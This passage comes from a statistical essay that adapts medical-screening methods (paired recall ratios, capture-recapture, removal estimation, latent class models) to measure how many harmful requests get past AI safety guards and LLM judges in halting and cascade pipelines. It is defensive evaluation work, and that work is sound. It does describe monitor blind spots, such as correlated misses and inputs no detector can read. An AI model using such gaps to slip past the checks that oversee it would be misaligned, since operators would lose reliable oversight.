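Schatzkin and colleagues also showed that McNemar's test can check whether a difference in recall could be due to chance. The test uses only the cases on which the two screening tests disagree. MRI found eight significant cancers that PSA missed, and PSA found one that MRI missed. If the two had equal recall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The size of MRI's advantage is much less certain, since an approximate 95% confidence interval for the recall ratio of 2 runs from 1.1 to 3.6.

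The ratio is reliable only if researchers check the positives of each test equally often and equally well. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, roughly a tenth of the men positive on each test withdrew, so researchers checked the positives about equally often, but they may not have checked them equally well. Every biopsy took 12 samples spread across the prostate, and if a scan had shown a suspicious area, the doctor took extra samples from it. Doctors found two of the seven cancers in men with a positive PSA test only because a scan had shown where to look. Men with a raised PSA level and clear scans had only the 12 samples taken, so the study may have undercounted the cancers that only PSA would find.

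Reviewers of flagged requests could introduce the same bias. If one detector highlights the suspicious passage and the other returns only a score, reviewers will probably confirm more of the first detector's flags. It is better to hide which detector raised the flag, as the study did with its patients.

### What adjustment changed

In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) tried to estimate absolute rates from the same study by extending the Begg and Greenes reweighting method to three tests. They used data from the 403 men who had completed all three. Of the 182 men with at least one positive result, 165 had a biopsy. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, and he had it because software that read the MRI scans separately had identified a lesion.

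| | Biopsied men only | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| MRI recall | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| Ultrasound recall | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| PSA recall | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| MRI false positive rate | 49.3% | 21.1% |
| Ultrasound false positive rate | 50.7% | 22.0% |
| PSA false positive rate | 19.3% | 8.4% |
| MRI recall relative to PSA | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| MRI false positive rate relative to PSA | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The false positive rates fell by more than half because the reweighted figures include the many men with three negative tests. The ratios hardly changed, but this isn't independent evidence that they are right. Men with three negative tests add the same number to every test's denominator, so only the 17 men who tested positive and withdrew could change the ratios.

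The relative false positive rate for MRI is higher here than in the original paper because Day and colleagues count MRI positives differently from Eldred-Evans and colleagues, reporting 97 instead of 72.

The recall estimates depend on the one man who had a biopsy after three negative tests. He had no significant cancer, so the method counted the other 220 men with three negative tests as having none either. If his biopsy had found significant cancer, the method would have counted all 220 as having it too, and MRI's estimated recall would have dropped from 88% to about 7%. The ratio of MRI's recall to PSA's would have stayed at 2.4.

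The adjusted false positive rates are much more trustworthy than the recall figures. Suppose 11 of the 220 men, or 5%, had a significant cancer. MRI's recall would then be about 55% instead of 88%, but its false positive rate would only rise from 21.1% to 21.7%, because its denominator of about 385 men would shrink by only 11. Harmful requests are usually far rarer than cancers were in this study, so an operator who runs every detector and labels every flagged request gets nearly exact false positive rates, but still doesn't know absolute recall.

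Some researchers fill this gap by assuming that several tests together miss almost nothing. *Screening for Cervical Cancer Precursors With p16/Ki-67 Dual-Stained Cytology* describes a study that checked only women who tested positive on at least one of three tests. It reports absolute as well as relative rates, on the grounds that almost no women with three negative results have the disease. The same assumption would be wrong for the two guards in the constructed example. Each catches 800 harmful requests and together they catch 880, so each would appear to have a recall of 91%, when the true figure is 80%.

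### Believing the positive or the negative

In medical diagnosis, the "believe the positive" rule counts a person as positive if either of two tests is positive. The "believe the negative" rule counts a person as positive only if both tests are.

A halting pipeline follows the "believe the positive" rule, since a flag from either detector blocks the request. An escalation cascade in which the second detector makes the final decision follows the "believe the negative" rule, because it blocks a request only if both detectors flag it. Fanshawe and colleagues describe a third rule, "believe the extreme", in which only people with an indeterminate first result take the second test. Google's cascade, which sends a request to a language model only if its probe score is in the middle range, is close to this rule. Anthropic's weighted average of two scores doesn't fit any of the three.

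When detectors tend to flag the same harmful requests, a halting pipeline catches fewer harmful requests than it would if the detectors were independent, but an escalation cascade catches more. In the constructed example, the cascade's recall is 72%, compared with 64% under independence.

The escalation cascade performs worse when A and B tend to flag the same harmless requests. If their false alarms were independent, they would both flag only about 100 of the 999,000 harmless requests, but they actually both flag 4,995. An operator who multiplied the two false positive rates would expect 86% of the cascade's blocks to be correct, when only 13% are.

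An operator can compare the two rules without knowing how many harmful requests there are. Broemeling illustrates this with an invented study in which 82 patients have both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer, and doctors biopsy only those positive on at least one. Among patients with cancer, 35 are positive on at least one scan and 14 on both, so believing the positive has 2.5 times the recall of believing the negative. Among healthy patients, the counts are 26 and 4, so it also has 6.5 times the false positive rate. For the two guards, the ratios are 1.2 for recall and 3 for the false positive rate.

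The log from either kind of pipeline is enough to compare the whole system with A alone, but not to compare A and B as alternatives. *Methods for Assessing Improvement in Specificity* (2009) points out that when a second test has to confirm the first, the relative rates are simple conditional probabilities. In the escalation cascade, B confirms 720 of A's 800 catches and 4,995 of its 9,990 false alarms, so adding B keeps 90% of A's recall and halves its false positive rate. In the halting pipeline, adding B multiplies A's recall by 1.1 and its false positive rate by 1.5.

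### How halting breaks the comparison

The paired design requires both detectors to check every request, but a halting pipeline skips B whenever A flags one. B's count of catches therefore leaves out every request that both would have caught.

In the constructed example, the log records 800 harmful requests as flagged by A and 80 as flagged by B. An operator who applies the method to these counts will estimate B's recall at 0.1 times A's, although the two are equal, and the relative false positive rate at 0.5 instead of 1. If the operator reverses the order of the detectors, the estimated ratio of B's recall to A's changes from 0.1 to 10.

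The missing part is easy to isolate:

B's recall relative to A = (harmful requests only B catches / harmful requests A catches) + (share of A's harmful catches that B would also flag)

The first term, from the log, is 80 / 800, or 0.1. The second could be anything from zero to one, so the true ratio is between 0.1 and 1.1. To find the ratio, the operator runs B on the 10,790 requests that A flagged. B flags 720 of the 800 harmful ones, which brings its total of harmful requests flagged to 800 and the ratio to 1. B also flags 4,995 of the 9,990 harmless ones, and counting these corrects the relative false positive rate.

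This adds about 1% to B's workload. It needs no new labels if reviewers already read everything the pipeline flags, and nobody has to review requests that pass.

The same repair takes more work in an escalation cascade, where B hasn't checked the requests that A passed. The operator would have to run B on all 989,210 of them and have reviewers read the 5,075 it flags. Running B on a random sample of the passed requests would reduce the work but make the ratio less precise.

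Another solution for a halting pipeline is to randomise which detector goes first. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021) explains that the 1987 method also works when each person takes only one of two tests, provided that the disease is equally common in both groups. Random assignment makes this true on average. If A goes first on a random half of the million requests and B on the other half, each will catch about 400 harmful requests when it goes first, which gives the correct ratio of 1.

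Random ordering also shows how much A and B overlap. B catches about 400 harmful requests in the half of requests where it runs first, but only about 40 in the half where it runs after A. The difference means that A and B would both catch about 360 harmful requests per half-million, or 720 per million. Users are normally unaffected, because the order doesn't change what the pipeline blocks.

The drawback is lower precision. With these numbers, the 95% margin of error on the ratio is about 14%, compared with about 3% when both detectors check the same requests. The paired comparison is more precise because an unusual batch of harmful requests affects both detectors alike.

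Sometimes the two groups aren't comparable even after randomisation. Alonzo and Kittelson designed a study for two cervical cancer tests that doctors couldn't perform at the same time. Each woman was randomly assigned one test and took the other only if the first was positive. In a later trial of this kind, women could withdraw after learning which test they would get first, and more withdrew from the group whose first sample had to be taken by a health worker than from the group who collected their own. If those who withdrew were at higher risk, the disease would be less common among the women who remained in the health-worker group.

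van de Ven and colleagues avoid the problem by using only people who have the disease and were positive on their first test:

B's recall relative to A = (share of A's catches that B also flags) / (share of B's catches that A also flags)

For the two guards this is 0.9 / 0.9, or 1. The formula works because both shares have the same numerator, the overlap, which cancels. An operator could use it to compare detectors that screen different services by running each one on the harmful requests the other has caught. Harmful requests could be more common on one service than the other, but they would have to be of similar kinds for the overlap to cancel.

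### How much harm gets through

A serious objection to relative recall is that it doesn't measure how much harm gets past the detectors, which a safety team usually needs to know. If two guards each catch 800 harmful requests, 720 of them the same, their relative recall is 1 whether both miss another 120 harmful requests or another 7,120. Each guard's recall is 80% in the first case and 10% in the second. An operator could therefore pick the better of two detectors without learning that both are very poor.

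The counts still put an upper limit on recall. Each guard caught 800 harmful requests and missed 80 that the other caught, so neither guard's recall can exceed 800 / 880, or 91%. In IP1-PROSTAGRAM, the PSA test found 7 of the 17 known significant cancers, so its recall among the men tested was at most about 41%, leaving aside those who withdrew. Eldred-Evans and colleagues also cite a trial in which 68 of 146 men who died of prostate cancer had a PSA level below the threshold.

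The objection matters less when the operator is only choosing between the detectors being compared, because harmful requests that both miss will get through whichever one the operator keeps. Removing either detector lets through 80 more harmful requests per million, whether the number missed by both is 120 or 7,120. The operator therefore knows the difference in harm between the options without knowing the total.

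The operator also has to weigh that difference against false alarms, and a pair of ratios isn't enough to do that. Chock, Irwig and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*, recommend calculating how many extra false positives a test produces for each extra true positive. MRI at the lower threshold found seven more significant cancers than PSA and raised 22 more false alarms, or about three per extra cancer. Adding B behind A produces about 62 false alarms for each extra harmful request caught.

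This figure depends on prevalence, as Chock and colleagues note. If harmful requests were ten times rarer and the detectors' error rates stayed the same, there would be about 620 false alarms per extra catch, although the relative recall and relative false positive rate would not change. An operator therefore can't assume that the trade-off on one service will hold on another.

The operator needs the total number of missed requests to decide whether to launch a service or pay for a third detector. If A and B together miss 120 harmful requests per million, a third detector can catch at most 120 more, but if they miss 7,120, it could catch far more than A and B do now. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to label a random sample of passed requests or make an assumption about how the detectors' misses are related.

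## Bowel cancer screening: estimating the cases every test missed

Capture–recapture is a way to estimate, without reading the passed traffic, how many harmful requests got past both detectors. The name comes from wildlife censuses, in which researchers catch animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996, *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature*).

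Suppose a biologist marks and releases 50 fish in a pond, then catches 40, of which 10 have marks. Marked fish make up a quarter of the second catch, so the 50 marked fish are probably about a quarter of all the fish, and the pond holds about 200:

total = first catch × second catch / number caught twice

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* (2022) lists four assumptions behind this formula: the population stays the same between catches, no marks are lost or misread, the two catches are independent, and every animal is equally likely to be caught. Stored requests easily satisfy the first two. The other two are much harder to satisfy because some harmful requests are more obvious than others. If the same fish are easy to catch both times, the second catch contains too many marked fish and the estimate is too low.

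Goldberg and Wittes (1978), in *The Estimation of False Negatives in Medical Screening*, applied the method to screening programmes that don't follow up everyone with a negative result. Two tests take the place of the two catches. With a little algebra, the formula gives the number of missed cases directly:

cases both tests missed = cases only the first caught × cases only the second caught / cases both caught

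Everyone counted on the right-hand side tested positive at least once, so doctors don't have to examine anyone with two negative results. But the method requires at least two independent ways of detecting the disease. Goldberg and Wittes tried it on a breast cancer programme with four roughly yearly examinations and long-term follow-up of everyone screened, and the results supported its use.

The method works much less well when the second test is a repeat of the first. GPnotebook's *risk chance of missing colorectal cancer if symptoms plus a negative fit* summarises a study of 319 patients with bowel cancer who had each taken two stool tests. Both tests were positive in 290 patients, one was positive in 22 and neither was positive in 7. An analyst who didn't know about those 7 would estimate at most 0.4 missed cancers, however the 22 were divided between the first test and the second.

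### Six tests and no diagnosis for the negatives

Lloyd and Frommer (2004), in *Estimating the false negative fraction for a multiple screening test*, studied a bowel cancer programme in which people took six consecutive tests. Nobody checked whether those with six negative results had cancer, although some took a further screening test so that the researchers could evaluate the first six. Lloyd and Frommer wanted to estimate the false negative fraction, the share of people with cancer who test negative all six times.

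Kapparis and Frommer (1985), in *Immunological detection of occult blood in bowel cancer patients*, tested six stool samples per patient for hidden blood. With the standard test, 52.1% of the samples from cancer patients were positive, but 28% of these patients tested negative on all six. If each patient's results had been independent, only about 1% would have. The likely reason for the difference is that some tumours bleed often and others rarely or never.

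Lloyd and Frommer's model allows for this by giving each person with cancer their own probability of testing positive. Each person's six results are independent, but the results are dependent across the whole group because the probability varies from person to person. The probabilities follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can be shaped like a hump, a slope or a U. The analyst fits the distribution to the observed results and uses it to calculate how many people with cancer would have no positive test.

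A beta curve that reproduces both of Kapparis and Frommer's figures, 52.1% of samples and 28% of patients, is steeply U-shaped. Under this curve, more than half of the patients would test positive either less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. Screening never detects the patients who almost never test positive, so any estimate of their number depends on the shape of the curve where there is least data.

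*A Bayesian Approach to Estimate and Validate the False Negative Fraction* compares two models on bowel cancer data from this type of programme. The last column shows each fraction as a number of missed cancers.

| Model | Estimated share missed | 95% credible interval | Missed for every 100 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta distribution | 26.4% | 12.3% to 65.0% | 36 (14 to 186) |
| Logistic regression | 23.3% | 12.4% to 37.5% | 30 (14 to 60) |

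The two models' central estimates are close, but their upper limits differ widely. Under the beta model, the programme could plausibly have missed nearly twice as many cancers as it found, while the regression model's upper limit is 60 missed for every 100 found. The beta model predicted results held back from the fitting slightly better, but this only weakly supports its wider interval, because a model can predict recorded results well and still be wrong about cancers that nobody recorded.

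Other methods make different assumptions about the cases every test missed. In a companion paper, *Regression‐based estimation of the false negative fraction when multiple negatives are unverified* (2004), Lloyd and Frommer worked without the beta curve. They estimated false negative fractions for people with various observed test histories, then used logistic regression to extrapolate to those who never tested positive. In *Estimation of the false negative fraction of a diagnostic kit* (2006), Ranyimbo and Held averaged over many possible regression models instead of choosing one, and found that the estimate still depended largely on the covariance structure they assumed in advance.

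Sangnawakij and Böhning (2023), in *On repeated diagnostic testing in screening for a medical condition*, estimated the mix of easy and hard cases from St Vincent's Hospital data in Sydney. Results were available only for people who had tested positive at least once. They concluded that finding 90% of cancers would take two weeks of testing instead of the one week the hospital used.

Even with more flexible models, estimates of the total can have unlimited error when many individuals are almost impossible to catch, as Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) show in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*. They propose estimating only the number of individuals whose chance of being caught exceeds a stated threshold.

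The same limit applies to guards. If a service also received 1,000 harmful requests in a language that neither detector could process, no estimate based on the requests the detectors caught would include them.

### Borrowing the association from healthy people

Two tests give too few results per person to fit a curve. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture–recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, assume that any association between the tests takes the same form in people with the disease as in people without it, instead of assuming that the tests are independent.

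In a paired screen-positive design, the only unknowns are how many of the people who test negative on both tests have the disease and how many don't. These two numbers add up to a known total, which gives one equation. Assuming that the tests have the same association in people with and without the disease gives a second, so the analyst can solve for both numbers.

Böhning and Patilea found that screening data often contradict independence. They also tried their estimators on several studies in which everyone's disease status was known, and the new estimators did better than the older ones. An operator would still have to decide what "the same association" means, and Fanshawe and colleagues describe several versions:

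- The same ratio: a positive result on one test multiplies the chance of a positive result on the other by the same factor in both groups.
- The same odds ratio: the number positive on both times the number negative on both, divided by the product of the two numbers positive on only one, is equal in both groups.
- The same kappa: the tests agree beyond chance to the same degree in both groups. Kappa equals the phi correlation when both tests flag the same share of a group.

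The choice makes a large difference for the two guards in the constructed example. Suppose the operator runs both guards on all million requests, so the overlap is known, and reviewers correctly label every request that either guard flags. The true number of harmful requests that both miss is 120.

| Assumption | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|
| Independent among harmful requests | 9 |
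| Same kappa for harmful and harmless requests | 118 |
| Same odds ratio | 1,748 |
| Same ratio | 41,714 |

The kappa assumption gives nearly the right answer only because the correlation in this example happens to be about 0.5 among both harmful and harmless requests. The same-ratio assumption cannot hold here. B is 50 times as likely to flag a harmless request that A flags as it is to flag the average harmless request. Among harmful requests, that ratio can be at most 1.25, because B already flags 80% of them and can't flag more than 100%.

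All four estimates use the same counts, and those counts can't show which assumption about the association is right. In *A two-stage estimation for screening studies using two diagnostic tests*, Li, Chu and Nie (2011) explain that the disease rate among people who test negative on both tests can't be determined without an additional assumption. In *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out that models that assume the same association in both groups have enough free parameters to fit the data perfectly, so they can serve only as a sensitivity analysis.

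Liu and colleagues used prior information about the tests instead. Their data came from 5,727 people who had each taken two stool tests. Of the 367 with at least one positive result, 29 had cancer or a large polyp, and nobody checked the other 5,360 people. The next table shows the pair's estimated sensitivity under different assumptions about each test, and the number of missed cases each estimate implies.

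| Assumed sensitivity of each test | Estimated sensitivity of the pair | 95% credible interval | Implied missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 52% | 3% to 99% | 27 |
| At least 10% | 40% | 17% to 83% | 44 |
| At least 50% for one and 60% for the other | 81% | 65% to 96% | 7 |
| At least 80% | 95% | 86% to 99% | 2 |

The third row uses expert opinion and published results, so it is the most credible. But an analyst who starts by assuming both tests are good will conclude that they missed very few cases. The estimated specificity of the pair was 94% in every row, because nearly everyone screened was healthy.

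### When nothing is caught twice

The capture–recapture formula doesn't work for a pipeline that stops at the first flag, because it divides by the number of cases caught twice, which is always zero in the pipeline's log.

*Error Rates in Cervical Cytological Screening Tests* (1974) describes data with the same structure. A laboratory retested a sample of women three months after a negative result. Researchers scaled up the number of positives in that sample to all the women who had tested negative, and took the result as the number of cases the first test had missed. In the constructed example, B acts as the retest and finds 80 harmful requests that A missed. This method gives A a miss rate of 80 out of 880, or 9%, but the true rate is 20%. The estimate is too low because the method treats the retest as perfect.

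Fisheries biologists use a method called removal estimation, whose formula allows for misses in the second round. They close off a stretch of stream and fish it twice with equal effort, keeping the first catch out of the water so that no fish is caught twice. The drop from the first catch to the second indicates what share of the population they removed the first time.

Write *N* for the total and *p* for the share of the available fish caught in each round. The first round catches *Np* and leaves *N*(1 − *p*) in the water, so:

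first catch = *Np*

second catch = *N*(1 − *p*)*p*

first catch − second catch = *Np*²

Squaring the first catch gives *N*²*p*², and dividing that by *Np*² leaves *N*:

total = (first catch)² / (first catch − second catch)

In a pipeline, each detector's catches are the requests it flagged that reviewers confirmed as harmful, so reviewers need to label only flagged requests. The formula is valid only if both detectors catch the same fraction of the harmful requests that reach them. If B catches at least as many harmful requests as A, the divisor is zero or negative and the formula gives no usable answer.

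In the constructed example, A catches 800 harmful requests and B catches 80:

800² / (800 − 80) = 889

The pipeline caught 880 and missed 120, so its recall is 88%. The operator would conclude that it missed only nine and that its recall is 99%.

The estimate is wrong because dependence between the detectors reduces B's catch to 40% of what reaches it, compared with 80% for A. Under the formula, B's small catch implies that few harmful requests were left, but many remain that B can't recognise. If the detectors had been independent, B would have caught 160, and the formula would have given exactly 1,000.

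The operator wouldn't see the problem from a confidence interval. Chance alone might plausibly move the number B catches from about 62 to 98, but the estimated number of misses would then range only from 5 to 14.

Yang's tests, in which every detector checked all 560 harmful actions, show the same thing with real detectors. Removal estimation failed badly for the two Claude judges, which are similar. If they had run in a halting pipeline, the first would have caught 501 actions and the second 30. The formula estimates that two actions got past both, but 29 did. The method worked reasonably well for two very different detectors, the text-matching rules followed by one of those judges. The rules would have caught 485 actions and the judge 68. The formula estimates 11 misses, and the true figure is 7.

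### Recording the overlap would not fix the estimate

An operator might hope to solve the problem by running B on the requests that A flagged, which would reveal the 720 harmful requests that both detectors catch. The ordinary capture–recapture formula then gives:

800 × 800 / 720 = 889

This is the same wrong answer that removal estimation gave. If two detectors have equal recall, the number of cases both catch equals the first detector's catch minus the number only the second catches, here 800 − 80 = 720. Removal estimation already implied the correct overlap, so measuring it doesn't change the estimated total.

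Measuring the overlap does help when the detectors are independent but unequal. Suppose B's true recall is 40% and its errors are unrelated to A's. The log would again show 800 catches by A and 80 by B, and removal estimation would again give 889. But running B on A's flags would now show that B catches 320 of them, for a total of 400, and 800 × 400 / 320 gives the correct figure of 1,000.

The new runs therefore correct for a difference in recall but not for dependence. With *a* and *b* for the two recalls and *c* for the covariance among harmful requests, as before, the capture–recapture estimate comes to:

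estimated total = true total × *ab* / (*ab* + *c*)

In the example, this is 1,000 × 0.64 / 0.72. If the detectors had complementary strengths, the estimate would be too high instead. The operator can't calculate *c* without knowing how many harmful requests both detectors missed, which is the number the formula was meant to estimate.

### How the answer changes with dependence

Since the operator can't measure the dependence, the most useful thing to do is to calculate the number of misses for a range of plausible values. If the two detectors have equal recall and a correlation of *r* among harmful requests, B catches a share *p*(1 − *r*) of what A misses, instead of *p*. The ratio of the second catch to the first is then:

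second catch / first catch = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

The ratio here is 80 / 800, or 0.1. With that ratio, each assumed correlation gives a value for *p*, and dividing 800 by *p* gives the total. Every row of this table fits the log exactly.

| Assumed correlation | Recall of each detector | Harmful requests missed by both | Recall of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (removal estimate) | 90.0% | 9 | 99.0% |
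| 0.15 | 88.2% | 27 | 97.1% |
| 0.25 | 86.7% | 43 | 95.3% |
| 0.50 (the truth in this example) | 80.0% | 120 | 88.0% |
| 0.60 | 75.0% | 187 | 82.5% |
| 0.75 | 60.0% | 453 | 66.0% |
| 0.80 | 50.0% | 720 | 55.0% |

Yang's pairs of language-model judges had correlations from 0.15 to 0.60, which would put the number of misses between 27 and 187. The removal estimate of nine is well below even this wide range. Two runs of the same test can be more strongly correlated. In the repeated stool tests that Fanshawe and colleagues analysed, the correlation among patients with cancer was 0.67, although there were only ten such patients. A correlation that high would mean about 263 misses.

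The estimate rises faster as the correlation increases. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.25 adds 34 misses, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.75 adds 333, and the estimate grows without limit as the correlation approaches 0.9. We can't rule out the bottom rows of the table from the log alone, but we can use labels for some of the passed requests to do so. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of those requests and found nothing harmful, the upper limit of 361 misses calculated earlier would exclude any correlation above about 0.72.

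## Tuberculosis tests in two populations: estimating without a reference label

Unlike the methods so far, which all require correct labels for at least some requests, latent class models can be used without any. The analyst treats each case's true status as a hidden, or "latent", variable, and infers the share of positive cases and the tests' error rates from how often the tests agree.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests can be enough to estimate error rates without a reference label if everyone takes both and the data come from two populations with different rates of the disease. Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

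| Mantoux | Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 14 | 887 |
| positive | negative | 4 | 31 |
| negative | positive | 9 | 37 |
| negative | negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | | 555 | 1,322 |

### Six equations and six unknowns

Write *a* and *b* for the recalls of the two tests, *f* and *g* for their false positive rates, and *q* for the prevalence in one population. If the tests err independently among the sick and among the healthy, then:

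share positive on both = *qab* + (1 − *q*)*fg*

share positive on the first only = *qa*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*f*(1 − *g*)

share positive on the second only = *q*(1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*g*

The share negative on both tests is whatever remains, so it adds no equation. One population gives three equations for five unknowns. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, a second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its own prevalence, which makes six equations for six unknowns.

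The equations have a mirror-image solution in which "sick" and "healthy" change places. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the standard test is positive more often in sick people than in healthy ones. Their estimates are:

| | Mantoux | Tine |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |

The estimated prevalence is 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. In a check on 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%.

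The agreement is good, but it tests only part of the model, because there was no similar check on the false positive rates. The confirmed cases also came from the same research at the sanatorium. Hui and Walter consider independence reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But Mantoux and Tine are both skin tests that look for a hardened swelling after 48 hours, so a healthy person who reacts to one may well react to the other.

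Equal accuracy in the two populations is also hard to verify here. By the model's estimate, only about 15 people in the school district had the disease, so the recall figures are based almost entirely on sanatorium patients.

An operator with two services could have the same problem. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three language-model judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of agent runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest third. If one service has longer conversations than the other, a detector's recall could easily differ between them.

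### What happens when the guards are dependent

Suppose an operator runs both guards from the constructed example on every request to two services. The guards are equally accurate on both services, but their errors are dependent, as before. Hui and Walter's equations then have an exact solution, and it is wrong:

| | True value | Hui and Walter's method |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of each guard | 80% | 90% |
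| False positive rate of each guard | 1% | 0.45% |
| Harmful requests per million on the first service | 1,000 | 7,022 |

Both guards flag the same 4,995 harmless requests per million. Independent detectors with low false alarm rates would almost never flag the same harmless request, so the model counts most of these shared false alarms as harmful requests that both guards caught. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes errors in the same direction. When tests are positively correlated, latent class analysis overestimates both sensitivity and specificity.

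The operator would get no warning, because the wrong solution reproduces every count. Adding more services wouldn't help if the guards behave the same way everywhere, because the wrong rates would fit each new service perfectly too, with a wrong prevalence for each.

### Why no number of services rescues a halting log

In a halting pipeline, the method fails even if the detectors really are independent. The log merges "both flagged" with "only A flagged", which leaves two equations per service:

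share A flagged = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*f*

share B flagged after A passed = *q*(1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*)*g*

Adding more services does not make up for this. Four services give eight equations for eight unknowns (four error rates and four prevalences), but the equations are partly redundant.

We can see why by plotting each service as a point, with the share A flagged on the horizontal axis and the share B flagged on the vertical axis. A service with only harmless requests would sit at one point and a service with only harmful requests at another. Every real service receives a mixture of both kinds of request, so its point lies on the straight line between those two.

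Two services are enough to determine that line. Each further service falls on the same line and adds only its position along it. The line takes two numbers to describe and each service's position takes one more, so *S* services give *S* + 2 independent facts, always two fewer than the *S* + 4 unknowns.

With complete verdicts, the operator also knows the share that both detectors flagged. Under independence, that share must equal *a* × *b* at the harmful end of the line and *f* × *g* at the harmless end. Apart from the mirror image, only one pair of points on the line meets both conditions, and Hui and Walter's method gets the error rates from that pair.

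A halting log has no such condition. The horizontal position of any point on the line can be read as A's recall, and dividing the vertical position by the share that A passes gives a recall for B. The point can be the harmful end if neither position is negative and the two add up to no more than 100%. The harmless end must meet the same limits, and all the observed services must lie between the two ends.

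The next table gives two sets of error rates that produce identical logs on two services with a million requests each. Detectors A and B are independent in both columns. In the left-hand column, B has 40% recall, which is what it would need to produce the log in the constructed example if it were independent of A.

| | Higher recall | Lower recall |
|---|---|---|
| A's recall | 80% | 40.5% |
| B's recall | 40% | 7.1% |
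| A's false positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| B's false positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| **First service:** harmful requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| A flags (harmful + harmless) | 800 + 9,990 = 10,790 | 810 + 9,980 = 10,790 |
| B flags (harmful + harmless) | 80 + 4,995 = 5,075 | 85 + 4,990 = 5,075 |
| **Second service:** harmful requests | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| A flags (harmful + harmless) | 8,000 + 9,900 = 17,900 | 8,100 + 9,800 = 17,900 |
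| B flags (harmful + harmless) | 800 + 4,950 = 5,750 | 850 + 4,900 = 5,750 |

On the first service, 120 harmful requests get through in one case and 1,105 in the other. A third service would also fit both columns unless more than half of its traffic was harmful. The right-hand column would have twice as many harmful requests for that service as the left-hand column.

These are only two of infinitely many solutions. With these logs, A's recall could be anywhere from 1.8% to 91%, and B's from 0.6% to 100%. The false positive rates vary much less, at most 1.1% for A and between 0.4% and 0.5% for B, because nearly all the traffic is harmless in any solution close to the truth.

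Adding more detectors doesn't help either. Each one added to the end of the pipeline introduces two unknowns, its recall and its false positive rate, and only two more facts about the line. A data set known to contain only harmful requests would fix one end of the line, but knowing that every request is harmful is the same as having labels.

Randomising which detector goes first would let the operator estimate the share of inputs that both would flag. The operator could then apply Hui and Walter's method, but would still have to assume independence.

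### Different models, the same fit

Dependence between two detectors can be included in the model, but this adds unknowns and therefore requires more tests. Three tests are enough for a single population if they are independent, because the eight patterns of results give seven equations for seven unknowns. If they are not independent, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) concludes that the resulting estimates "clearly have no basis".

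Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that models that allow for dependence give biased estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence when they assume the wrong form of dependence. With few tests, measures of fit may not show which form is right.

According to the *dentistry* entry in R Documentation, one of the data sets they analysed contains five dentists' judgements of whether X-rays showed early tooth decay. In *randomLCA*, Beath (2017) fitted several models to the same 3,869 cases. The scores below use the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better.

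| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Decayed or healthy, dentists independent | 15,021.6 |
| Decayed or healthy, some cases harder to judge than others | 14,944.7 |
| No separate groups, only a continuous scale of severity | 14,938.3 |

The data are strong evidence against independence. All five dentists reported decay in 100 cases, while the independent model predicts only 58. The two better models differ by just six points. One assumes two groups and gives the dentists sensitivities from 40% to 86%. The other uses a continuous scale with no line between decayed and healthy, so sensitivity isn't defined. The data don't require two groups, but Beath prefers them for this analysis because earlier researchers had assumed them.

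The same question applies to harmful requests. If harm is a matter of degree and detectors differ mainly in how strict they are, the hidden groups that a model finds may not match the operator's policy.

More detectors would help distinguish the models, but few operators have enough. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that even ten tests usually aren't enough to distinguish two common forms of dependence.

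Labels for some of the cases are more useful. NIH's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* summarises a follow-up by Albert and Dodd, who found that the estimates hardly depend on the assumed form of dependence when true status is known for even a small percentage of cases. For rare harms, a small percentage may not be enough. The two-group dentistry model puts about 18% of cases in the decayed group, whereas in the constructed example a random 1% of a million requests would contain about ten harmful ones.

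Latent class models are still useful when the alternative is worse. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but much less than treating an imperfect test as always right.

### Asking the same judge ten times

Operators can produce many verdicts cheaply by asking a language model a question repeatedly. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested whether a latent class model can estimate error rates from such verdicts. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per question and with three prompts. The researchers withheld human labels from the latent class model, then used them to check its estimates.

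On the half-correct, half-incorrect set of questions, ten repeated verdicts carried as much information as one or two independent ones, because a judge that misreads a question once will usually misread it again.

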